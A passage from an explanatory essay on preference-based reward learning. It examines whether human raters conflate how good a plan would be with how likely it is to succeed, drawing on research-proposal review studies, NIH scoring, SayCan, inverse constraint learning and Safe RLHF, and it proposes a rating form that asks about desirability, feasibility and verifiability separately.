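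This suggests that training hides much of the variety without destroying it. The library could use the same method to get several repair plans, including unusual ones. But the method doesn't correct the reward, so a reward model trained on the old ratings could still give the unusual plans lower scores.

### Estimating a bias that raters share

A developer could instead try to remove the bias from the labels. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for each rater's bias to the Bradley-Terry model. The developer first names an attribute, such as length, and $g$ records whether an answer has it. If $\theta_k$ is how much rater $k$ favours the attribute, then

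$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\,r(A) - r(B) + \theta_k (g_A - g_B)\,]}}$$

Training estimates the biases along with the reward, and the system then learns only from the reward.

The votes can show that one rater favours long answers more than another, but not how much raters favour them on average. Adding 1 to the reward of every long answer and subtracting 1 from every rater's bias leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable, like the one between the librarian's worth and her believed chance of success. The developer therefore has to decide whether long answers are better or everyone is biased towards them. By default, the method keeps long answers about as common as they were before preference training.

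The researchers first tested this on answers signed with different first names, using 60 simulated raters that they gave a shared bias towards women's names. A small model signed its answers with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training, 96% after ordinary training, and about 55% after training with the correction. Across two models and two planted biases, the correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

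With real raters, the correction removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training added. In the small model, the average answer grew from 289 tokens to 385 with ordinary training, and to between 335 and 341 with the correction. Some of the remaining extra length may be worth keeping, because longer answers are sometimes better. But nobody knows the right length, so this result is harder to interpret than the one with planted biases.

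Other methods remove biases from an existing reward model. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), correcting for length, position, hedging and stated confidence together left one reward model's accuracy on a standard test unchanged at 85.4%. But correcting one bias can make another worse. When Ferrara and colleagues tried an older length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens but used more formatting than under ordinary training.

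None of these tests dealt with familiarity. Ferrara and colleagues' method could in principle handle it, because the method allows attributes that vary by degree and a base model can score any answer for familiarity. But a developer who used the method to keep typical answers about as common as before would be treating the raters' whole shared preference for them as bias.

That could be a mistake if familiar plans work more often. Suppose two ways of repairing the catalogue would give the same result, worth 10, but the familiar one succeeds 90% of the time and the unusual one 60%. A well-informed rater would value them at 9 and 6. If the developer treated that gap of 3 as bias towards the familiar and removed it, the library would lose 3 on average each time the system chose the unusual method. If both methods succeeded 90% of the time and the gap came only from taste, the library would lose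 nothing when the developer removed it. The votes would look the same in both cases, so the developer would have to measure how often each method works to tell them apart.

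## Research proposals scored separately for merit and feasibility

If a developer can't tell whether raters voted against a plan because they disliked it or because they doubted it would work, the developer could ask for the two judgments separately, then find out which plans work. Researchers have done something close to this with research proposals. Expert reviewers scored merit and feasibility on the same form, and other researchers later carried out some of the proposals.

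Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected 49 proposals from experts and 81 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading language model. Each proposal described a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording or ordering the instructions it receives. An AI model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each proposal.

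The reviewers gave each proposal five scores from 1 to 10:

- Novelty: how different the idea is from existing work.
- Excitement: how exciting and influential it would be "if executed as a full project".
- Feasibility: how easily a typical PhD student in computer science could carry it out in one or two months.
- Expected effectiveness: how likely it is to work better than existing methods.
- Overall: how good the idea is, on a scale tied to acceptance at a major AI conference.

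Excitement is close to desirability but not identical to it, because a project can be carried out and still fail. Two of the other questions cover feasibility, one on whether a student could do the work and one on whether the method would then succeed. The former librarian doubted plan A on both counts.

These are the correlations between the scores, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship:

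| Score | Correlation with overall score | Correlation with excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.854 | |
| Novelty | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| Expected effectiveness | 0.642 | 0.565 |
| Feasibility | 0.097 | −0.031 |

We can also use the correlations to estimate how much each score matters when the others stay the same. If we predict the overall score from excitement, expected effectiveness and feasibility together, a rise of one standard deviation in excitement raises the predicted score by 0.74 standard deviations. The same rise in expected effectiveness raises it by 0.21, and in feasibility by only 0.07.

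This is evidence against the claim that raters generally give lower scores to whatever looks hard to do. It is weaker evidence that they ignore the chance of success, because expected effectiveness did affect the overall score.

### Why feasibility had so little weight

The separate question may be part of the explanation. A reviewer who has just explained her practical doubts in one box may feel free to leave them out of the next. If so, developers could keep much of a rater's doubt out of a merit score by giving her a separate place to record it. But every reviewer filled in the same form, so the study can't show whether the extra box made a difference. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of reviewers for only an overall score and checking whether they score hard projects lower than the other half does.

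Another possible explanation is that the projects covered a narrow range of difficulty. The feasibility scores varied about as much as the excitement scores, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.0 points. But the feasibility scores averaged about 6.5, and the form described a 6 as a project that a student could complete with reasonable planning. Si and colleagues had chosen prompting research partly because people can do it quickly and cheaply, and they had told the AI system to consider feasibility. Much of the variation was therefore between manageable projects and easy ones, which matters for the student's schedule but has little effect on the quality of the finished research.

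The wording of the overall question also matters. Conference reviewers judge finished papers and rarely care how long the work took, so a reviewer who imagined the proposal as a submitted paper had good reason to ignore how hard it would be to carry out. She might have answered differently if asked which project to give to a student.

### What happened when people carried out the proposals

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human proposals and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random proposal on it. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the data they used, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from AI.

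| Score | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but those final differences weren't significant when the analysis used one average score per project.

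Some of the fall may be due to chance. The AI proposals that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI proposals in the first study. The human proposals that people carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human proposals. When only a few reviewers score each proposal, an unusually high average is partly luck and tends to drop when the work is scored again. If we start from the averages for all the proposals instead, effectiveness falls by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ones, which is a smaller gap than the one in the table but still large.

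The average scores of the human ideas hardly changed after execution, so reviewers had judged the group well, but they had not judged the individual ideas well. Among human ideas, the correlation between expected effectiveness and effectiveness after execution was 0.02, and among AI ideas it was 0.17. With so few projects, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would be distinguishable from zero, so a modest ability to predict which ideas would succeed could have gone undetected. Still, these scores give a developer little reason to trust an expert's forecast about a single proposal.

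### What the reviewers had misjudged

Almost all the proposals turned out to be feasible in the form's sense of the word. Of the 66 researchers who signed up, 23 didn't finish, but only one stopped because of the proposal, which was too vague to carry out. The reviewers therefore lost little by giving feasibility so little weight. They erred more in judging whether the methods would work.

Many reviewers of the proposals had assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote of an AI proposal, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments were run, reviewers could see the results. They also noticed problems that reviewers of the proposals had mostly missed, such as weak comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and doubtful measures of success.

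Practical limits affected some projects. One AI-generated proposal for making answers fit different cultures excited a reviewer because native speakers would judge the results. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for having no human evaluation. The same thing happened to six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six hardly changed the results, so these substitutions explain little of the fall.

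The fall in excitement doesn't show that the earlier excitement scores were wrong. Before execution, reviewers rated how exciting a project would be if somebody carried it out. Afterwards, they rated the paper, including its disappointing results. If the librarian values a full repair at 10 and the attempt fails, she can rate the failed repair low and still have been right about what a successful one would be worth. To test desirability ratings, researchers would have to take only the projects that worked and check whether they were as exciting as reviewers had expected. Few of the 43 would qualify, since a 6 on the form meant a noticeable improvement and both groups averaged below 5.

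The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain this way, because an idea is equally novel whether or not it works. Reviewers spent an average of 53 minutes on the finished papers and 32 on the proposals, so they may have found more existing work that resembled the ideas. Poor results may also have lowered their opinion of the rest of a project.

The first set of overall scores put the AI ideas 0.79 points ahead, but after execution they were 0.56 points behind. A developer who had trained a system on the first scores would have rewarded it for ideas that turned out worse when carried out. The reviewers had too little doubt about the ideas, unlike the librarian, whose doubt may have been out of date. This is good evidence that when nobody will carry out the plans during training, the reward should still include some judgment of whether they would succeed.

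Separate scores don't solve the problem on their own. The developer could multiply excitement by expected effectiveness, but a 6 for effectiveness doesn't mean a 60% chance of success. Even if reviewers had stated probabilities, the developer would still need some evidence that their forecasts were higher for good proposals than for bad ones.

### AI proposals in 2026

The AI proposals in these two studies came from a 2024 model, which much stronger models have since replaced. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six current models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature as of 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. Experts who reviewed a sample of both, without knowing which was which, rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

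This comparison is harder than the earlier one because published papers usually report something that worked, whereas 37 of the 49 experts in the 2024 study had thought up their proposals on the spot. Still, reviewers find current AI proposals weakest on expected success.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also trains a system specifically to write proposals, and bases most of its reward on three equally weighted scores. One is an AI judge's combined rating of the proposal's feasibility, significance, specificity and supporting evidence. The other two measure how closely the proposal's research choices and citations match those of a real paper. The researchers removed the experimental results from the real papers, so the system learns which directions people pursued but not which ones succeeded.

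The trained system beat the strongest open-source rival by 14.0%, mainly because its proposals were more novel. An AI judge gave the scores, and nobody carried out the proposals. The 2024 proposals had also looked novel before anyone tried them, so this result is weak evidence that the new ones would work.

A judge who reads only a proposal can easily prefer an untested version. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the original versions, which researchers had carried out. A judge reading only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and letting the judge search for related work didn't prevent this. With only 26 pairs, the judge's accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

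*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can spot an unsound method before anyone spends time on it. It turns 1,099 conference submissions back into proposals and labels each with the reviewers' separate score for soundness. This avoids relying on an overall score that mostly reflects excitement. However, the reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores may partly reflect results that the proposals leave out.

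### Teaching models what experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models predict experts' choices between safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

The form had one score for the research question and intended result, another for the approach, and a third for the proposal overall. The first two scores separate a project's aim from its method, which is close to separating desirability from feasibility. The instructions also told researchers to overlook it if a project was slightly too long for the four months available, because somebody would adjust it later, but to take marks off a project that needed a drastic change of direction. A developer could similarly tell the librarian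 to ignore problems that the system could fix along the way.

The researchers' first opinions agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. But among revised scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, it was 68%. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

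Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they put different weights on importance, novelty and how manageable the project was, or combined them differently. In a further 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle some of the disagreements about expectations, but not how much importance should count against difficulty.

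The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

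A perfect score on this test would show that a model shares experts' preferences, not that it can recognise research that will succeed. Nobody has carried out the proposals in the 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied 38 of the preferred answers. The experts had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that this wasn't enough for a considered opinion. In the execution study, reviewers who spent three times as long on each proposal still couldn't reliably pick the ones that worked.

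### When people prefer the safer idea

Other studies have found that people lean towards what seems feasible or familiar. In *The selection of creative ideas after individual idea generation*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2010) asked people to generate ideas and then choose among them. People tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas at the expense of original ones. When the researchers told them to choose creative ideas, they chose more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices.

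This shows a trade-off between feasibility and originality rather than between feasibility and desirability. An original idea may be bad, and a useful idea that will work is often a good choice. The result does show that the instruction matters, and it may also have mattered for the reviewers who scored proposals as if they were conference papers.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examined a real competition for medical research grants. Each of 142 experts evaluated 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, whereas in the 2024 study novelty and the overall score rose together.

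The two studies measured novelty differently. Reviewers in the 2024 study rated it themselves, so a reviewer who liked a proposal may have raised all its scores, including novelty. Boudreau and colleagues calculated novelty by comparing a proposal's combination of keywords with earlier publications, so a reviewer's enthusiasm couldn't affect it. The reviewers in the grant competition also helped decide where money would go, which gave them more reason to worry about failure.

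The novel proposals' low scores could have several causes. A reviewer might expect a novel project to fail, find it hard to judge because she knows of nothing similar, or simply prefer familiar work, as raters may do with familiar text. Boudreau and colleagues think the limits of experts' ability to evaluate new ideas explain the pattern better than self-interest does. If they are right, the reviewers needed more help understanding the novel proposals, and a separate feasibility score might have changed little.

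### Importance and feasibility at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, now asks reviewers to score importance apart from feasibility. Its new framework covers most research grant applications due from 25 January 2025. Reviewers previously gave separate scores for significance, innovation, approach, the investigators and their research environment. The new framework groups these into three factors:

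| Factor | What reviewers consider | How they record it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance and innovation | Score from 1 (best) to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | Score from 1 (best) to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Investigators and environment | Adequate, or an explanation of what is missing |

The first two factors cover whether the project should be done and whether it can be done well. NIH wanted reviewers to concentrate on these questions instead of a long list of criteria. It also wanted to reduce the advantage that famous scientists and universities get from their reputations, so the third factor has no score of its own. A serious gap in expertise can still count against an application.

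Reviewers also give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a strong and lasting influence on its field. They consider all three factors but have no formula for combining the scores, and an application doesn't have to be strong on every factor to do well. The overall score is therefore meant to combine importance with the chance of success. This makes sense for a funder, which has to decide whether to pay for an attempt that may fail.

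Eblen, Wagner and colleagues found in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (2016) that, under the old NIH system, the approach criterion influenced the overall score more than any other. Feasibility barely mattered in the 2024 study of AI research ideas, but the NIH criterion was much broader. It covered both whether the experiments would answer the question and whether the team could carry them out, so it is closer to expected effectiveness and feasibility combined.

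It is too early to say whether the new framework leads to better research. Reviewers discussed the first applications in mid-2025, and many of the projects will run for four or five years. Comparing grants from before and after the change will also be difficult, because NIH introduced the framework for most applications at once and changed how it pays for grants in the same year. Randomly assigning applications to the old or new form would have made the framework's effect easier to measure.

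An AI developer could copy the two scores without copying the overall one, which NIH needs because it has to rank this year's applications.

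## Systems that learn constraints and values separately

Some AI systems learn what people want and what is possible from separate sources, and combine the two only when choosing an action. NIH reviewers, by contrast, combine importance and feasibility in their heads.

### Letting a solver decide what is possible

Someone buying a computer may know that she wants it for publishing, but not which processors work with which other parts. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues therefore distinguish features, which the buyer has preferences about, from components, which the seller can choose. The buyer answers questions about features. A program stores the rules for which components fit together, works out the features of each combination, and looks for the buildable computer she would like best.

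Knowing her preference on each feature may not be enough. Suppose she prefers a light laptop to a heavy one and a large screen to a small one. If no light laptop has a large screen, the program can't decide which to give up without also knowing how much each feature matters to her. This problem is common because the most preferred outcome is often infeasible, as *Constraint-based Preferential Optimization* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2005) points out.

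Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation*, describe programs that learn this from choices. The program looks for the option

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in F} \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(y)$$

where $\phi_i(y)$ measures feature $i$ of option $y$, $w_i$ is how much the user cares about that feature, and $F$ is the set of options that satisfy every rule. The program shows her a few options from $F$ and she picks one. It adjusts the weights so that her pick scores higher than the others. A solver, which is software that searches for the best option a set of rules allows, then finds a new recommendation, and the process repeats until she is satisfied.

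In one experiment, 20 simulated users chose among more than 700,000 possible computers. Sixteen rules set which parts could go together. After 50 to 70 questions on average, the program could recommend a computer only 10% worse than the best one for that user. A real shopper might give up before then, but Dragone and colleagues note that a seller could reduce the number of questions by offering fewer combinations.

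Every computer on the screen can be built, so a buyer who knows this has no reason to reject one as impossible, and her choices reflect only what she values. If a new part comes out, the seller updates the rules for what can be built and keeps her preference weights. This works because somebody can write the rules down, but there is no such list of rules for determining whether an AI system can repair 60,000 catalogue records.

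*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes a method that can ask users to compare infeasible options, which Boutilier and colleagues regard as wasted effort. Finding valid options can take a solver so long that the user has to wait between questions, so the method can show her options that break some of the rules, as long as she can still compare them sensibly. In a routing task, for example, each city offers a prize and the route has to collect a minimum total. A user can say which of two routes she prefers even if both fall short of the minimum, but not if a route consists of two unconnected pieces. The solver enforces all the rules at the end. The method needed fewer questions than earlier ones and found better solutions, both for routes and for computer configurations.

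This suggests that people's opinions of options they can't have are worth collecting. The learned weights also carry over to new problems, such as a different set of cities, if the user's priorities stay the same.

### Language models in front of the solver

Recent systems often use a language model to turn ordinary language into input for a solver. In *LAPPI* (2025), a trip planner, GPT-4 suggests sights and scores them according to what the traveller says she likes. A solver then picks a connected route that fits the time available. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) found that language models were unreliable at solving such problems by reasoning alone, but could translate people's requirements and preferences into code for a solver.

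The translation can still go wrong. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a chat interface to optimisation software whose user repeatedly asked for the shortest possible delivery delay. The interface combined delay with the other goals in a single total. Suppose one plan takes two days and costs $100, while another takes one day and costs $200. If each day of delay counts as $50, the totals are $200 and $250, so the software picks the slower plan. The interface did what the user wanted only after she used a term few library users would think of, "lexicographic optimization", which means minimising delay first and using the other goals to break ties.

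*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) studies requests that nothing in a catalogue can satisfy. A simulated customer wants a certain kind of car and adds two or four further requirements, such as a maximum price and a minimum fuel economy, but no car meets them all. The system should find out which requirement matters least to the customer and drop it.

One method asks about each requirement and estimates its importance from the answer. After extra training, it matched the customer's preferences 48% of the time. Another method, which reads the whole conversation before judging what matters, dropped the right requirement 56% of the time. A random guess would be right 25% of the time with four requirements and 50% with two, so there is a lot of room for improvement. The models were small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. The customers were descriptions that GPT-5 wrote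 to fit randomly chosen priorities, and real customers may be less consistent.

The library would have the same problem if it asked for a full repair by Friday without taking the catalogue offline. Even if the system had learned that the library wanted all three things and couldn't have them together, it would still need information about which one to give up.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

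When nobody can write down the rules, a system can learn from experience what it can do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot with an arm and a set of learned skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". If someone says she has spilled her drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the robot can't use one.

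SayCan gives each skill two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{skill is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{situation})$$

The first number is the probability that a language model, PaLM, assigns to the skill's description as the next step in the plan. The second comes from a model trained on attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt counted as a success if two out of three people who watched a video of it agreed that it had succeeded. After the robot uses a skill, SayCan adds that step to the plan and scores every skill again.

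The researchers tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and people judged whether each plan would do what the instruction asked:

| Type of instruction | Number | Correct plans with both numbers | Correct plans with usefulness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% |
| Depends on the state of the robot or kitchen | 11 | 64% | 18% |
| Needs many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% |

Including the chance of success helped most when the right step depended on the situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. It raised the number of correct plans from two to seven, a large difference, though there were only 11 of these instructions.

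Developers can replace either half without changing the other. Replacing PaLM with a weaker language model lowered the share of correct plans from 84% to 70%, while the skills and their success estimates stayed the same. The language model caused 65% of the errors in the original system, so a current model would probably do better.

A robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. SayCan's robot carried out 74% of the instructions successfully in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one, although its plans were almost as good there, so a success rate measured in one place may not hold in another. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, the robot planned all 21 new tasks correctly but completed only 33% of them. SayCan considers one step at a time, but the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, all five will work only 33% of the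 time. A developer who wants to know whether the system can repair a catalogue should therefore measure its success at the whole job.

The formula also counts a failed step as no progress, which is reasonable if the robot drops a sponge but not if it drops a glass. The usefulness number measures how well a step fits the instruction rather than what anybody values, so SayCan shows how to add feasibility to a decision but not how to learn desirability from raters.

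### Inferring what is off limits

In inverse constraint learning, the developer already knows what people want and uses their behaviour to work out what they can't or mustn't do.

Suppose people can reach a library by walking across a lawn or by taking a longer path around it. A robot knows that they like short walks, but sees everyone take the long path. It might reasonably conclude that the lawn is off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a method. They use the usual model of a noisy chooser, in which a person takes path $\xi$ with probability

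$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed}} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

where $R$ is the known reward. The method looks for the constraint that rules out the paths people would have been most likely to take, provided that it doesn't rule out any path they actually took. It then adds further constraints one at a time until another would improve the fit too little.

The result depends heavily on the reward. Say the walk is 1 unit long across the lawn and 3 units long around it, and each unit costs 1. Now suppose that the lawn is open but muddy, and that people dislike mud enough to count it as 6 units of walking. If the robot doesn't know about the mud, it will get the wrong answer:

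| Reward the robot assumes | Lawn | Long path | Chance that a walker crosses the lawn | Chance that ten walkers all go around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | −1 | −3 | 88% | Less than one in a billion |
| Distance and mud | −7 | −3 | 2% | 83% |

With the first reward, the robot can explain why nobody crosses the lawn only by inferring that crossing is off limits, whereas the second reward explains it without a constraint. A wheeled delivery robot that learned the false constraint would always take the long way round, even though mud might not affect it.

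Here the robot mistakes a person's dislike for inability or prohibition. Freedman and colleagues studied the reverse error, in which a robot mistakes inability for dislike. Behaviour alone can't separate goals from the other things that shape it, so each method has to assume either the goals or those other things in order to learn the rest.

Scobee and Sastry sensibly learned the reward first, by recording people walking across an empty floor and inferring how much they cared about distance. They then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking around it. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three open squares as off limits. With a looser threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but might also have produced more false constraints.

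A developer could use the same idea with raters by first asking them to compare plans as if every plan would work, then asking them to compare the same plans given how likely each is to succeed. If their choices change, the difference is evidence of what they think the system can't do.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to learn constraints in more complicated settings. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to stay out of one region. They then gave the learned constraint to two other robots, one of which was the same robot with two legs disabled, and both performed as well as an expert that knew the real constraint. Two rival methods produced constraints that forbade too much. Robots using those constraints never entered the region, so the methods would have looked perfect if only violations were counted, but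 the robots earned less reward than ones that had learned no constraint.

Whether a constraint should apply to another robot depends on the reason for it. Scobee and Sastry treat anything "infeasible or prohibited" as a constraint. Their example is a car that stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and accelerates slowly because of a weak engine. A car with a better engine should accelerate faster but still obey the limit. Their method can't tell prohibited actions from infeasible ones, so a developer who upgrades a system doesn't know which of its learned constraints to remove.

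*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later research has extended the method to random environments, small numbers of demonstrations and several agents at once. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still requires a known reward, and gives this as the main difference from ordinary reward learning. This requirement makes the approach a poor fit for most RLHF, where developers are trying to learn the reward.

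### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) have raters judge a language model's answers separately for helpfulness and safety. A rater comparing a detailed answer to a dangerous question with a polite refusal may find the detailed answer more helpful and the refusal safer. If she could give only one label, she would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

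In Safe RLHF, raters first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The developers train a reward model $R$ on the first set of comparisons. They train a cost model $C$ on the second set and the safety marks, so that harmful answers have a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below it. Training then looks for the policy that solves

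$$\max\ \text{average } R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } C + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda C$ from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ when the system breaks the limit and lowers it when the system is well within it.

The researchers applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On a set of test requests, many designed to provoke harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

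Some of this improvement came from training on more data. To test the effect of separating helpfulness from harmlessness, the researchers had raters relabel the first round's answers with a single overall preference. Training on those labels made the model much more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers also tried combining the two scores with seven fixed weights, and none did as well as adjusting the weight during training.

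The two judgments also seem distinct. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme, the learned helpfulness score did not correlate significantly with whether raters marked an answer as safe.

Harmlessness, however, concerns desirability rather than feasibility. A system may be able to give a harmful answer, but raters object because they think the result would be bad. Safe RLHF therefore separates two things people value, helpfulness and harmlessness, and turns harmlessness into a limit. When a system becomes more capable, developers should revise their estimates of what it can do, but they have no reason to relax a limit on harm.

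A limit also suits harm better than it suits feasibility. Suppose a developer accepted only plans with at least a 50% chance of success. The system would choose plan B, which is worth 3.6, over a plan with a 40% chance of achieving something worth 20, which is worth 8 on average. Multiplying the value of success by its probability, as SayCan does, avoids this mistake when a failed attempt does no damage.

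Even for harm, a limit on the average can be too weak. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the system can meet a limit of zero while giving one very harmful answer in ten. Several later methods change how the limit works. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is writing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable $\lambda$, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to requests with images. All of these methods still limit harm, and none adds a judgment about whether the system could do what it proposes.

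### A form with three questions

The designs need different knowledge in advance, and an improvement in the system affects them differently:

| Design | What developers must already know | What to change when the system improves |
|---|---|---|
| Preference elicitation with a solver | The rules for what is possible | The rules |
| SayCan | Which attempts succeeded | The success estimates |
| Inverse constraint learning | What people want | Only the constraints due to inability, which the method can't identify |
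| Safe RLHF | How much harm to allow | Nothing about the limit itself |

A developer could combine parts of these designs in a form for raters. The version below is a synthesis, not a form that any of these researchers proposed. For each plan, it asks:

1. Suppose this plan succeeded completely. How good would the result be, compared with leaving things as they are?
2. How likely is this system to succeed at the whole plan? (A percentage, or "no idea".)
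3. If the system reported that it had finished, could you check whether it had succeeded? (Yes, partly or no.)

The questions measure desirability, feasibility and verifiability, in that order. None of the four designs covers verifiability.

A rater who cares much less about a full repair but is certain that it will work would vote the same way as the former librarian. Their answers on the form would show that only the former librarian would change her vote if the system improved.

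The developer would train the reward model only on answers to the first question. The system would then multiply worth by the chance of success, measured if possible, which avoids having to work out worth by dividing a score by a stated chance. If a failed attempt could do damage, the form would also need to ask how bad the damage would be. The developer would use "no" answers to the third question to decide which work to send to a specialist. Harm needs its own label, as in Safe RLHF, so that a higher success rate never overrides a prohibition.

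The evidence for such a form is indirect. Safe RLHF shows that developers can train a system on split labels, but its second label is about harm. Si and colleagues asked reviewers of research proposals for separate scores, but didn't use them to train a system. Neither study examined whether people could check the result.

A direct test would randomly assign half the raters to the usual single comparison and half to the form. The developer would train one system on each set of labels, then replace both with a more capable version without collecting new ratings. If the form works as intended, its labels should lose less of their usefulness after the upgrade.

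### What the form would cost

Asking raters more questions takes more time and so costs more. Dai and colleagues paid raters roughly $7 to $9 an hour on average. An extra minute on each of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $1,200 to $1,500 at that rate, or nearly $17,000 with specialists at $100 an hour. On a fixed budget, a form that took three times as long would yield a third as many comparisons, and random error in the estimates would grow by about 70%.

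*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) used about 40 questions per participant to learn how people would weigh the factors in allocating donor hearts. That was enough because the list of factors was fixed and only their weights had to be estimated. A reward model for open-ended plans has no such list and needs many more ratings.

The developer can save time by not asking every question every time. If someone has measured the system's success rate, the second question is useful mainly for checking whether raters know it. The third question could be asked once for each type of work instead of once for each plan, since a rater who can't read Hungarian will give the same answer for every Hungarian record.

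Safe RLHF found that raters agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single preference. In spot checks, the researchers also approved the raters' work more often, at least 90% of the time compared with less than 80% for single preferences. Raters probably differ in how they weigh helpfulness against safety, and separate questions remove that source of disagreement. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, though, because raters can share a bias.

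The second question will probably get the noisiest answers. In the study of research proposals, experts' forecasts of which human ideas would work had almost no correlation with the results. Asking raters for a percentage won't give them knowledge they lack. The worth question looks more promising, and it is also the one developers most need people to answer, because they can't measure worth by running the system.

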